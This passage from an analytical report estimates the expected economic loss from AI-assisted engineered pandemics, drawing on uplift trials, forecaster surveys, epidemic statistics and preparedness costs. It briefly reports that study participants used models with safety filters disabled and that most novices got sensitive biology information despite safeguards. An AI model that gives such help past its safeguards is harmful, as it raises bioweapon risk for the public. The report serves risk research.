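According to the proposal, the market could reach $3 billion to $5 billion within years. The proposal would also tie each developer's coupon to an independent safety rating, so that safer companies paid less. This is probably its best feature, because it could make disasters less likely even if the bonds paid for little of the damage.

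The terms of the payout would be hard to write. Waiting for a court to award damages is accurate but slow. A policy triggered by a measurable event, such as an AI system gaining access to resources above a set level, would pay out quickly, but the event might not coincide with a real catastrophe. Paying out when losses across the whole industry pass a threshold avoids having to blame one company, but it weakens each company's incentive to be careful. For a pandemic, the first two options would also require investigators to establish that an AI system had contributed, which could take years.

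Investors buy hurricane bonds partly because hurricanes have little effect on the stock market. An AI disaster would probably cause AI shares to fall, as the proposal acknowledges, and a pandemic would also hurt most other investments. The proposal suggests that investors could protect themselves by betting against technology shares. It adds that if the bonds failed to sell at plausible prices, this would suggest that the risk was higher than developers had assumed. But investors might also avoid the bonds because they would lose money on them just as their other investments were falling.

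A successful sale would give only a rough indication of probability. A 12% coupon could reflect an expected loss of 2% and a markup of 10 percentage points, or an expected loss of 4% and a markup of 8 points. The sale would reveal almost nothing about severity. Investors in a $500 million bond lose the same $500 million in a $1 billion disaster as in a $10 trillion pandemic, so they have no reason to work out which is more likely.

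## How much AI adds to the probability

Any estimate of the loss AI adds depends on how much AI raises the chance of an engineered pandemic. For the hypothetical $10 trillion pandemic, each extra 0.1 percentage points of yearly probability adds $10 billion to the expected annual loss. Researchers' estimates of the increase differ by far more than 0.1 percentage points, mainly because researchers disagree about what has prevented such attacks so far.

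Some think the main obstacle is a lack of expertise, which AI can reduce. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* quotes Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who worries that there may be many malicious people of average ability, and that one of them will eventually kill millions if AI makes it easy. Others think a lack of practical skill, materials or intent would still stop nearly everyone. David Manheim, who founded the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, told Transformer that there is so little terrorism because most people don't want to commit it.

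### The sceptical case

Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, reviewed the public evidence up to late 2024 and concluded that it did not support the popular concern about AI and biological risk. One reason they gave was that language models (the systems behind chatbots) had not helped people plan an attack any better than a search engine did. In an exercise that RAND, a US research organisation, published in 2024, 45 people drew up plans in teams. Some teams had only the internet and others also had a language model, but the plans made with a language model did not score significantly higher. OpenAI got a similar result with 100 people, half of whom had biology doctorates. An earlier study had reported that language models could help, but it had no comparison group.

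Second, they argued that getting information is only an early stage of an attack. An attacker also needs training, equipment and materials, and by some estimates only 30,000 people in the world have the necessary skills and access. Righetti's model starts from the same number, calculated as 20% of 150,000 biology doctorates. If AI improves only the planning, the chance of a successful attack may hardly change.

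The second argument has held up better than the first. The early studies tested models from 2023 and 2024, and a non-significant result in a small sample does not show that the effect is zero. Peppin and colleagues accepted that the early studies were exploratory and did not rule out a larger effect from later models. RAND's view has changed too. In the announcement of a biosecurity report (RAND, 2026), the lead author says that AI is lowering the technical, operational and motivational barriers to an attack, but this is an expert's judgement, not the result of a new experiment.

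### Written tests

AI systems now do very well on written biology questions. Leading experts averaged 22% on one widely used test of virology troubleshooting, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. Novices with access to language models scored 28%, and the latest models scored 55% to 61% on their own.

The novices' score comes from *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), which tested 57 people on eight sets of computer-based tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. People who could use language models were 4.16 times as accurate as people who had only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four tests with expert scores. Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. The models often did better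 alone than with a novice, which suggests that the novices didn't know how to use them effectively.

In response to results like these, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all strengthened their precautions in 2025, saying they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific background develop biological weapons. That statement does little to help economists estimate the probability, since a company could truthfully make it whether it thought the chance was 1% or 50%.

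Developers also run many of these tests themselves, so it matters who checks them. Homeland Security Newswire's *OUR PICKS* lists a review by SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, of the chemical and biological section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. SecureBio describes it as the first external review of its kind. The UK government's AI Security Institute runs its own tests and, according to NDTV Profit, scores the feasibility of AI-written protocols for sensitive laboratory work on a ten-point scale. Scores for bacteriology and virology passed the institute's threshold of five during 2025, and bacteriology was close to nine by 2026. EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026) reports that models in the institute's tests gave stronger answers to biology questions but still struggled to complete a design task from start to finish.

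Evidence from ordinary research suggests the same. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tested AI systems on 20 real decisions about what to do next, taken from the records of drug discovery and genomics laboratories. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria. The systems interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, although one-sentence hints showed that they had the relevant knowledge. If that pattern holds more widely, AI may help a trained biologist, who knows which hint to give, more than it helps a novice. The study is a company's preprint, and each system attempted each task only once. *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (Hall) describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that scientists use AI a great deal but get less help from it in the laboratory.

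### The laboratory trial

The best evidence on practical skill comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In the summer of 2025, the study recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks in a laboratory to attempt the same five tasks, which model parts of the work of producing a virus. All of them could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the newest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety filters switched off.

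| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 76 | 77 |
| Completed all three core tasks | 5 (6.6%) | 4 (5.2%) |

The difference could easily be due to chance. The researchers had expected 19% of people to succeed without AI and 40% with it. Far fewer did, so the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The researchers later pooled the results of all five tasks and estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have made success a quarter less likely, or more than two and a half times as likely. People with AI did get further on average, and more of them completed 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked.

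Righetti was a senior author on the trial, which is directly relevant to the first threshold in his model, a ten-point rise in the share of science graduates who can do the laboratory work. The counts in the table give a 95% interval for the difference that runs from about 10 points lower with AI to 7 points higher. This is fairly good evidence that mid-2025 models had not reached the threshold, even though the trial was too small to estimate ratios precisely. The evidence would be stronger if the participants had been graduates and had had more than eight weeks.

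The trial also left out some obstacles that sceptics emphasise. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks and did not require anyone to combine the tasks into one project. Succeeding in the trial is therefore much easier than succeeding outside it. The researchers also warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate for newer or better-equipped AI systems.

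### Wrong advice or lack of practice

Sceptics could read the trial as proof that the real barrier is hands-on skill, which biologists call tacit knowledge. Researchers at SecureBio and RAND tested that reading on one of the core tasks by going back to the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*). The task began with choosing materials, which people could do entirely on a computer.

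Of the 77 people with AI, 60 requested materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of those requests as correct. But many people had asked for extra materials and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used both the right materials and the right method, and 12 of those succeeded. The success rate at the hands-on stage was therefore up to 41% (12 ÷ 29), not 21% (12 ÷ 56). If all 60 had received correct advice and then succeeded at that higher rate, about 25 would have succeeded instead of 12.

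That is probably too optimistic, because the people who chose correctly may also have been better in the laboratory. Still, inexperience does not easily explain failures that began with wrong advice. Joe Torres, the trial's other senior author, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that mattered and that they handle badly written questions better.

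In a separate article, *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Mak and other colleagues at SecureBio go further (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026). They argue that some forms of misuse require only basic laboratory skills, so policymakers should not count on attackers' inexperience for protection. But Michael Imperiale, a virologist at the University of Michigan, told Hindustan Times that producing a deadly agent is not as simple as the theory suggests. A trial with current AI models would test both views, but none seems to have appeared by early November 2026.

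### From a laboratory result to a yearly probability

A trial like this one measures a single parameter in a chain such as Righetti's, the share of people who are technically able. His model without AI has 0.0081 capable attempts a year, of which people without biology doctorates account for 0.0021. Suppose that AI multiplies those people's ability by the trial's estimate and changes nothing else:

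- attempts per year = 0.0060 + 1.42 × 0.0021 = 0.0090
- yearly chance of an epidemic = 0.0090 × 20% = 0.18%, up from 0.16%

| Effect of AI | Yearly chance | Added loss per year |
|---|---|---|
| Ability × 0.74 (low end of the trial's interval) | 0.15% | Minus $1 billion |
| Ability × 1.42 (central estimate) | 0.18% | $2 billion |
| Ability × 2.62 (high end) | 0.23% | $7 billion |
| Both of Righetti's thresholds passed | 1.1% | About $100 billion |

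(The first three losses scale up his 2,000 expected deaths a year without AI, at his $8.75 million per death.)

On this evidence, mid-2025 models added about a fiftieth of the loss that Righetti expects once AI passes his thresholds. The calculation assumes that help with separate tasks carries over to a whole project and that AI does not help biologists with doctorates, who account for three quarters of the attempts without AI and whom the trial did not study. If they benefited equally, the central estimate would rise from $2 billion to about $7 billion a year.

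The probability could also rise without any gain in skill. If twice as many people without doctorates tried because they believed AI would help them, the yearly chance would rise by 0.04 percentage points, more than twice the effect of the measured uplift. There is some evidence that violent groups are interested in AI. The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) cites University of Cambridge research that found Boko Haram militants had used several AI tools, including for weapons engineering. But the weapons were conventional, and the finding is only weak evidence about how many people want to cause a pandemic.

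### How forecasters used the trial

In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the trial's results and then to estimate the wider risk. The median forecast across all 77 was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. The virologists were the least accurate, at 30% and 40%, and the superforecasters the most accurate, at 8% and 16%.

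The forecasters also estimated the chance that in 2028 people would cause, by accident or on purpose, an outbreak that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. The median was 0.3%. After 65 of them had seen the trial's results, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it alone and nine raised it, and the median fell to 0.2%. Although most had been badly wrong about the trial, more than half did not lower their estimates, apparently because they thought novices' laboratory skill was only one part of the risk.

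Their answers to hypothetical questions show roughly how large a part. If a repeat trial found that AI raised the success rate from 5% to 25%, the median risk would be 0.7% instead of 0.3%. If half of the participants succeeded, it would be 1.3%. A simple formula fits both answers:

risk multiplier = 1 + *w* × (ability multiplier − 1)

Here *w* is the share of the original risk that comes from people whose ability the trial measures. If a fivefold rise in ability multiplies risk by 2.3, *w* is 33%, and if a tenfold rise multiplies it by 4.3, *w* is 37%. The forecasters did not use this formula, but it suggests that they attributed about a third of the risk to novices. In Righetti's model, people without biology doctorates account for about a quarter of it.

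### Forecasts about AI and biology

In an earlier survey, Williams and colleagues asked 46 experts and 22 superforecasters how likely a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths was in a given year. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on the troubleshooting test described above.

AI met that condition almost at once. Most experts had expected it to take until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model matched a top team in April 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. Experts who stood by their conditional answers should then have put the risk at about 1.5% a year. But the median answer in Parry and colleagues' survey, which began after the o3 result, was still 0.3%. The two surveys had different participants and slightly different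 questions, which may explain some of the fivefold gap. The more likely explanation is that people find a test score more alarming when they imagine it than after AI has achieved it and no epidemic has followed.

The survey also asked what safeguards would do. The median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make an influenza virus. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies also prevented users from getting round their safeguards and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. For the invented $10 trillion pandemic:

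- added loss without safeguards = (1.25% − 0.3%) × $10 trillion = $95 billion a year
- added loss with safeguards = (0.4% − 0.3%) × $10 trillion = $10 billion a year

The safeguards would remove about two thirds of the total risk but nearly 90% of the part due to AI. These are opinions about measures that nobody has tested at this scale, but they suggest that the risk AI adds depends as much on policy as on what AI can do, and that anyone estimating it should state which safeguards they assume.

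### Forecasts about all AI harm

Two other surveys give much higher probabilities, but neither is about pandemics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey from May and June 2026 in which the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause a major harm event by the end of 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. An event counted if it killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. Forecasters mostly had in mind cyberattacks and errors in critical infrastructure, and they mentioned deliberate use of AI as a weapon less often.

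The same survey asked about an AI-related catastrophe in which more than 10% of humanity dies within five years. The median expert put the chance by 2050 at 1% if AI progresses slowly and 5% if it progresses rapidly. Comparing these estimates comes closer to measuring added risk, but they still cover every way AI might kill people.

In the other survey, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Westerman and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 risks. They defined a catastrophe by the thresholds given earlier, more than 1 million deaths or $100 billion in losses. The experts gave 18 of the risks more than a 10% chance of causing one between 2025 and 2030 if organisations and governments carried on as usual. NDTV Profit gives the figure for weapons and cyberattacks as 21%.

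That category includes biological weapons, but also hacking and autonomous weapons, according to MIT Sloan's summary. A cyberattack that cost $100 billion and killed nobody would count, so the 21% is not the probability of a pandemic. The figure is also an average. MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the survey, had each expert divide 100 points among five levels of harm and then averaged the answers. If 80% of experts had said 5% and the rest had said 85%, the average would also be 21%, even though most experts would have thought the event unlikely.

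| Survey | Event | Covers | Median or average answer | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues | More than 100,000 deaths | Human-caused epidemics | 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matched top virologists | Same |
| Parry and colleagues | At least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion | Human-caused outbreaks | 0.3%, then 0.2% | Same |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | At least 50 deaths or $100 billion | All AI harm | 62% (experts) by 2050 | 3.9% |
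| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | More than 10% of humanity dies | All AI-related catastrophes | 1% (slow AI) or 5% (rapid AI) by 2050 | 0.04% or 0.2% |
| Saeri and colleagues | More than 1 million deaths or $100 billion | AI-related weapons and cyberattacks | 21% by 2030 | 4.6% |

The last column shows each probability spread evenly over its period. The two surveys of general AI harm are hard to reconcile. Compared with the event in the last row, the Institute's event has the same money threshold, a far lower death threshold and a wider range of causes, so it should be more likely. But the Institute's experts implied only about a 15% chance of it by 2031, while the event in the last row, which covers only weapons and cyberattacks, was given a 21% chance by 2030.

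### The study that would settle most

The most useful new evidence would be a repeat of the laboratory trial with current models, because it could directly test whether AI has passed the ten-point threshold. That question accounts for much of the gap between an added loss of $2 billion a year and one of $100 billion. By the standard formula, a trial needs about 160 people in each group, twice as many as Hong and colleagues had, for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 16.6%. Confirming a 1.4-fold rise would take about 1,600 in each group, but a rise that small matters much less. Adding two groups of trained biologists, one with AI and one without, would show whether AI helps the people who account for most of the risk today.

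Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters what such a repeat would find. The median forecast was that 7% of the AI group would succeed in 2026 and 11% in 2030. A result near 17% would therefore surprise most of them. But AI took only months to match top virologists on a written test, which experts in the earlier survey had expected to take years.

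## How many people would die

Researchers disagree about the death toll as much as they do about the probability, so the expected loss would be uncertain even if the probability were known exactly. The average epidemic in Righetti's model kills 2.5 million people, while the larger pandemic in Stix and colleagues' report kills at least 2 billion. If both studies valued a death at the same amount, this difference alone would make the second loss at least 800 times the first. No engineered pandemics are on record, so the best available evidence comes from natural epidemics.

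### Averages that depend on rare events

Suppose a historian has records of 100 epidemics. Ninety killed 10,000 people each, nine killed 1 million each, and one killed 100 million.

- total deaths = 0.9 million + 9 million + 100 million = 109.9 million
- average = about 1.1 million
- average without the largest epidemic = 100,000

One epidemic accounts for 91% of the deaths and makes the average 11 times as high. Suppose that each new epidemic has a 1% chance of being a huge one. Somebody who observed 50 epidemics would have a 61% chance (0.99^50) of never seeing a huge one, and would then probably conclude that the average epidemic kills about 100,000 people. When a distribution has a fat tail, people who estimate the average from experience will usually get a number that is too low.

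*Estimated Future Mortality from Pathogens of Epidemic and Pandemic Potential*, a chapter by Madhav, Oppenheim and colleagues in a World Bank volume, shows the same pattern in simulated pandemics. It uses a catastrophe model to simulate 100,000 versions of next year. Respiratory epidemics kill an average of 2.5 million people a year in the simulations, but most of the epidemics are tiny.

| Deaths in the epidemic | Share of epidemics | Share of all deaths |
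|---|---|---|
| Up to 80,000 | 93% | 0.02% |
| 80,000 to 8 million | 2.3% | 3% |
| 8 million to 50 million | 3.1% | 29% |
| More than 50 million | 1.4% | 68% |

(The match with Righetti's 2.5 million is a coincidence. His figure is deaths per epidemic, and this one is deaths per year.)

The yearly average is more than three times the 720,000 deaths that Fan and colleagues estimated. Madhav and colleagues still consider it a lower bound because it covers only some natural diseases and leaves out laboratory accidents and deliberate attacks.

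### What the historical record supports

Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, collected death tolls for 72 epidemics since 429 BC. The median epidemic killed 76,000 people, and the mean death toll was 4.9 million. Four epidemics (the Black Death, the Plague of Justinian, the 1918 influenza and HIV/AIDS) account for about 82% of the deaths.

The largest epidemics fit a power law in which each tenfold increase in deaths makes an epidemic about four times rarer. Epidemics ten times as large therefore contribute about 2.4 times as much to the average, and the average keeps growing as the analyst allows for larger ones. This is called an infinite mean. The result held when Cirillo and Taleb randomly changed every death toll by up to 20%, and when they removed up to seven epidemics from the data.

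The true average can't be infinite, because an epidemic can't kill more people than are alive. Cirillo and Taleb therefore capped the toll at 7.7 billion, the world population in 2020, and got an average of 7 million deaths per epidemic. This is higher than the raw data's average of 4.9 million because 72 epidemics are too few to include the worst possible ones.

The physicist Álvaro Corral doubts that the data show a power law. In *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"* (2020), he fitted a log-normal distribution to the same 72 epidemics and found that it described them equally well. A log-normal distribution has a finite mean even without a cap. He also drew 72 simulated epidemics from it, and they showed the same patterns that Cirillo and Taleb took as signs of an infinite mean.

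This dispute matters less to an economist than to a statistician, because a finite mean can still be high. By the standard formula, Corral's curve has an average of about 25 million deaths per epidemic, but more than half of that comes from epidemics that kill more people than the world has. Capping deaths per epidemic at 7.7 billion lowers the average to about 14 million, which is still twice Cirillo and Taleb's figure.

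Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021), in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, asked how often large epidemics occur. They compiled 395 epidemics from 1600 to 1945, and stopped there because later vaccines and treatments cut some epidemics short. Their measure is intensity, the share of the world's population that an epidemic kills per year. It also follows a power law, in which each tenfold increase makes an epidemic about five times rarer. At the rate of outbreaks seen since 2000:

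- an epidemic as intense as the 1918 influenza occurs about once in 400 years
- an epidemic as intense as COVID-19 occurs about once in 59 years

If environmental change tripled the rate at which new diseases emerge, the 400-year interval would fall to 127 years. The 59-year interval is probably too short because it is based on the 2.5 million deaths a year that countries reported. The World Health Organization's estimate of excess deaths is about three times as high, and using it on the same curve would make such a pandemic roughly half as frequent.

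The two methods give quite similar estimates for very large pandemics. An epidemic with the intensity of the 1918 influenza that lasted three years would kill about 137 million people today. In Madhav and colleagues' simulations, a pandemic of that size occurs about once in 300 years. The worst pandemic in 1,000 years kills about 220 million, and a toll of 2 billion would be about nine times that.

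Extrapolating further, Marani and colleagues estimated in a conference abstract that a pandemic killing most of humanity would occur more often than once every 12,000 years, even if a vaccine took only a year. But the estimate assumes that the curve keeps its shape far beyond the data, since the most intense epidemic in their record killed about 0.6% of humanity a year.

### Could the expected loss be infinite?

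Economists have argued about the same problem in climate policy. Martin Weitzman, in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), showed that the expected loss from a catastrophe may have no finite value, a result known as the dismal theorem. Data on rare disasters are scarce, so even an analyst who learns from every new observation must allow for outcomes much worse than any on record, with probabilities that fall only slowly as the outcomes get more severe (a "fat tail"). If hardship also grows without limit as consumption approaches zero, the worst cases can outweigh all others in the expected loss.

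Take the measure of hardship used earlier, 1 ÷ consumption. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a catastrophe that halves consumption, and each further halving is half as likely as the one before.

| Consumption falls to | Chance | Hardship | Chance × hardship |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1% | 2 | 0.02 |
| 1/4 | 0.5% | 4 | 0.02 |
| 1/8 | 0.25% | 8 | 0.02 |
| 1/16 | 0.125% | 16 | 0.02 |

Each row adds 0.02 to expected hardship and the rows continue forever, so the total is infinite. Cost-benefit analysis then no longer works, because any measure that made all these outcomes slightly less likely would appear to be worth almost any price.

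Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, agreed that Weitzman had made an important point about the choice of distribution, but replied that the theorem holds only under limited conditions, including a fat enough tail. If each further halving in the example were a third as likely as the one before, instead of half as likely, the rows would shrink and add up to 0.06.

Robert Pindyck challenged the other condition in a 2011 symposium. He argued that it makes little sense for the value of an extra dollar to rise without limit as people become poorer, and that any upper limit makes the expected loss finite, however fat the tail. In the example, the total is 0.2 if we stop after ten rows and 0.4 if we stop after twenty, so it still depends on a limit that nobody can measure. In the same symposium, Weitzman (2011) wrote that he was "far more committed to the simple basic ideas"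 of his approach than to its technical details.

The objections to the theorem hold if the analyst counts only a pandemic's deaths. At most 8 billion people can die, so at $10 million per death the loss can't exceed $80,000 trillion, and the expected loss is finite. The theorem could apply again if the analyst also counted the survivors' hardship and assumed it could grow without limit.

Weitzman's basic idea still matters because the worst cases can dominate an average without making it infinite. If an analyst believes that engineered pandemics kill 2.5 million people on average, then allows for a 1 in 1,000 chance of one killing 4 billion, the average rises by 4 million deaths to about 6.5 million. No existing data could show whether the chance is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000, so analysts should report how much their result changes with the worst case they allow.

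### Choosing a historical comparison

Many analysts use one past pandemic as a guide instead of fitting a curve. The table takes death tolls and populations for the two older pandemics from Cirillo and Taleb, and excess deaths for COVID-19 from the World Health Organization.

| Pandemic | Deaths | Share of world population | Same share of 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black Death | 137.5 million (75 million to 200 million) | 35% | 2.8 billion |
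| 1918 influenza | 58.5 million (17 million to 100 million) | 2.5% | 200 million |
| COVID-19, 2020 and 2021 | 14.9 million | 0.2% | 15 million |

Using the Black Death instead of COVID-19 as the benchmark multiplies the death toll by nearly 200. Stix and colleagues' assumption that 25% to 35% of humanity would die has a precedent in the Black Death, if the medieval estimates are right. But the Black Death killed people who didn't know what caused the disease, and it lasted more than twenty years by Cirillo and Taleb's dates. Madhav and colleagues leave bacterial diseases such as plague out of their model because treatments now exist.

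The 1918 influenza is a better guide than COVID-19 to how fast a severe disease can spread around a connected world, though doctors then had no antibiotics or influenza vaccine. COVID-19 is the best guide to how modern governments and households respond, but a poor guide to how deadly the next pandemic will be. Madhav and colleagues object to treating the two as equivalent because the 1918 influenza killed a far larger share of humanity.

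An engineered pandemic could be worse than any natural one because an attacker may want to kill as many people as possible and can try again after a failure. Natural selection favours pathogens that spread, whether or not they kill. The historical curves don't include deliberate attacks, so they can't set an upper limit on how many people one could kill.

However, causing a catastrophe is much harder than intending one. Natural evolution has produced few severe pandemics over an enormous number of trials, while an attacker would have only a few attempts. Madhav and colleagues point out that the death toll of an extreme pandemic could be lower than their model predicts if governments imposed mass quarantines, or far higher if society collapsed.

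Evidence from natural pandemics suggests Righetti's average is low and 2 billion deaths is too high for a central estimate. In Madhav and colleagues' simulations, epidemics with more than 80,000 deaths kill about 36 million people on average, roughly 15 times Righetti's figure. His figure might still be right, since his attackers work alone or in small groups and his epidemics can kill as few as 10,000 people. A toll in the billions is possible, but an analyst should give it a small probability and show how much it contributes to the total.

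### A fictional pandemic with 60 million deaths

Other death tolls come from exercises for officials. In February 2025 the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a security organisation in Washington, took 14 senior leaders and experts through a fictional pandemic at the Munich Security Conference. *Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe* (Severance, O'Prey and colleagues, 2025) describes the scenario, in which an extremist group uses AI tools for biology to cause the outbreak.

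| Date in the scenario | Cases | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 15 July 2026 | 54,712 | 821 |
| 12 August 2026 | 363,333 | 9,715 |
| 14 August 2027, when vaccination begins | 856,763,136 | 60,206,021 |

The total is about 0.75% of the world's population, four times the share that COVID-19 killed in its first two years. Consultants at Deloitte built the epidemiological model for the exercise, but the scenario is not a forecast. The organisers wanted a crisis serious enough to test how leaders would respond, and they did not estimate how likely it was. The participants found the scenario plausible, and one of the report's findings is that AI is "raising the ceiling of possible harms", but a discussion among 14 people can't establish how severe those harms could be.

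Other exercises have assumed quite different death tolls. NTI's 2020 exercise ended with more than 50 million deaths, and another in the same series with more than 120 million. In Clade X, an exercise described by PreventionWeb, 150 million people died within a year. Organisers choose tolls they consider alarming enough for an exercise, so averaging these numbers would not show how many people a real pandemic would kill.

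### How defences lower the toll

In the NTI scenario, deaths rise almost twelvefold in the first four weeks, which means they double about every eight days. At that pace, detecting the outbreak and responding eight days earlier would halve the number of deaths before the response begins. More than 99.9% of the deaths come after those four weeks, while the world waits for a vaccine.

Protective equipment slows the spread in the meantime. Suppose each case infects three others, and good masks and cleaner air reduce that by 40%, to 1.8. After ten rounds of infection:

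- without protection: 3^10 = about 59,000 new cases in the tenth round
- with protection: 1.8^10 = about 360 new cases

The gap would narrow later as more people became immune, but by then a vaccine might be ready. If protection reduced the number of people each case infects below one, the outbreak would shrink by itself. Protective equipment for power, water and transport workers would also help keep essential services running, as the economic models mostly assume they will.

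The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development, wants the world to be able to produce a vaccine within 100 days of identifying a new threat. CEPI's *New models of health-defence collaboration* cites modelling which suggests that having vaccines that quickly might have prevented more than eight million COVID-19 deaths, over half of the excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. The number of lives saved in a future pandemic would depend on manufacturing and public trust as well as research.

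### What preparedness costs

International estimates put the cost of adequate pandemic preparedness at about $30 billion a year worldwide, of which about $10 billion is unfunded. *The cost of pandemic preparedness*, from the University of Leeds, disputes these figures, arguing that the evidence behind them has become circular.

Most of the estimates are also based on a disease like COVID-19. RAND's *Scaling Pandemic Preparedness and Response Cost Estimates for Disease Transmission Modes* (January 2026) estimates how the costs would change for diseases that spread in other ways. It uses percentages to compare each cost with that of a respiratory pandemic.

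| | Respiratory | Spread by insects | Spread by bodily fluids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance and detection | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Extra capacity in health systems | 100% | 30% | 1% to 5% |
| Research on vaccines, treatments and equipment | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Manufacturing them | 100% | 20% | 1% |

If the four items cost $10 billion each for a respiratory disease (an invented figure), the total would be $40 billion, compared with $25 billion for a disease spread by insects and a little over $20 billion for one spread by bodily fluids. Surveillance and research cost the same in every case, so they are a sensible purchase for a government that doesn't know which kind of disease it will face. RAND based its percentages on how many people each kind of disease tends to infect and did not fully account for how deadly it is, so the percentages are less reliable for an engineered pathogen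 that killed an unusually large share of the people it infected.

To see what the spending might save, suppose that $30 billion a year reduced the toll of every pandemic by 10% (also invented). At the $580,000 per death implied by Fan and colleagues, the yearly loss avoided would be:

- natural pandemics: 10% × 2.5 million × $580,000 = $145 billion
- attacks by individuals and small groups, with AI: 10% × 14,000 × $580,000 = $0.8 billion

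The programme would be worth nearly five times its cost, and almost all of that value would come from protection against natural pandemics. It would break even if it reduced deaths from natural pandemics by only about 2%. Even a government that doubts the risk of AI-enabled attacks would therefore have good reason to pay for preparedness.

The economist Alex Tabarrok argues that AI makes the case stronger. Tabarrok (2026), in *Pandemic Preparation is AI Safety*, published in September, compares AI with a tutor who stands beside a person and helps with each problem, where a manual can only describe it. AI should also speed up vaccine research, but he warns that faster science won't produce faster protection unless institutions can act quickly. He recommends six measures:

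- monitoring wastewater for signs of disease
- prediction markets
- libraries of vaccines developed in advance
- plans for human challenge trials, in which volunteers agree to be infected
- a pandemic trust fund
- temporary partnerships between governments and companies, like the one that sped up COVID-19 vaccines in the United States

Tabarrok says that none of the technologies is very expensive or needs much continued attention. That matters to him because he doesn't expect politicians to stay interested between pandemics.

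Righetti is probably right that AI raises the value of preparedness, but how much depends mainly on how many people each epidemic kills. His model adds 12,000 deaths a year, only 0.5% of the 2.5 million expected from natural pandemics. If the epidemics in his model killed 36 million people on average, as the larger natural ones do in Madhav and colleagues' simulations, the rise in their yearly probability from 0.15% to 1.05% would add about 324,000 deaths a year, or 13%.

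## The published estimates compared on common assumptions

Righetti's added loss of $100 billion a year is a fifth of the $500 billion a year that Fan and colleagues estimate for natural pandemics. It would be wrong to conclude that AI-assisted attacks would do a fifth as much harm. Righetti's figure covers 12,000 deaths a year and theirs covers 720,000, which is sixty times as many. The dollar figures are closer because he values each death about fifteen times as highly. The main estimates differ in many such ways:

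| Estimate | About AI? | Deaths | Value per death | Losses counted | Probability | Time span | Headline figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stix and colleagues, larger pandemic | Yes | 2 billion to 2.8 billion | $50,000 | Deaths | None | One event | $120 trillion |
| Stix and colleagues, smaller pandemic | Yes | Not stated | None | Economic cost of COVID-19 | None | One event | $14.4 trillion |
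| Righetti, attacks by individuals and small groups | Yes | 12,000 added a year | $8.75 million | Deaths | 1.05% a year, up from 0.15% | One year | $100 billion |
| Jones, human extinction | Yes | Everyone | $10 million | Deaths | 1% | Ten or twenty years | $100,000 per person |
| Posner, bioterrorism | No | 100 million | $7 million | Deaths, plus an allowance for other harm | None | One event | $1,000 trillion |
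| Lloyd's, pandemic | No, any origin | Not stated | None | Output | 2.9%, probably per year | Five years of losses | $13.6 trillion, or $396 billion expected |
| McKibbin and Fernando, mild pandemic | No | More than 15 million | None | Output | None | 2020 only | $2.4 trillion |
| El Turabi and Saynisch | No | Not counted | None | Output | 3% a year | First year of losses | More than $60 billion a year |
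| Fan and colleagues | No | 720,000 a year | About $580,000 on average | Deaths and lost income | Varies with severity | One year | $500 billion |

### What can be compared

Stix and colleagues' $120 trillion is the loss from one event, while Righetti's figure is a yearly average, so the two are not directly comparable. Jones's $100,000 is a payment made beforehand to remove a risk, so it is not directly comparable with either.

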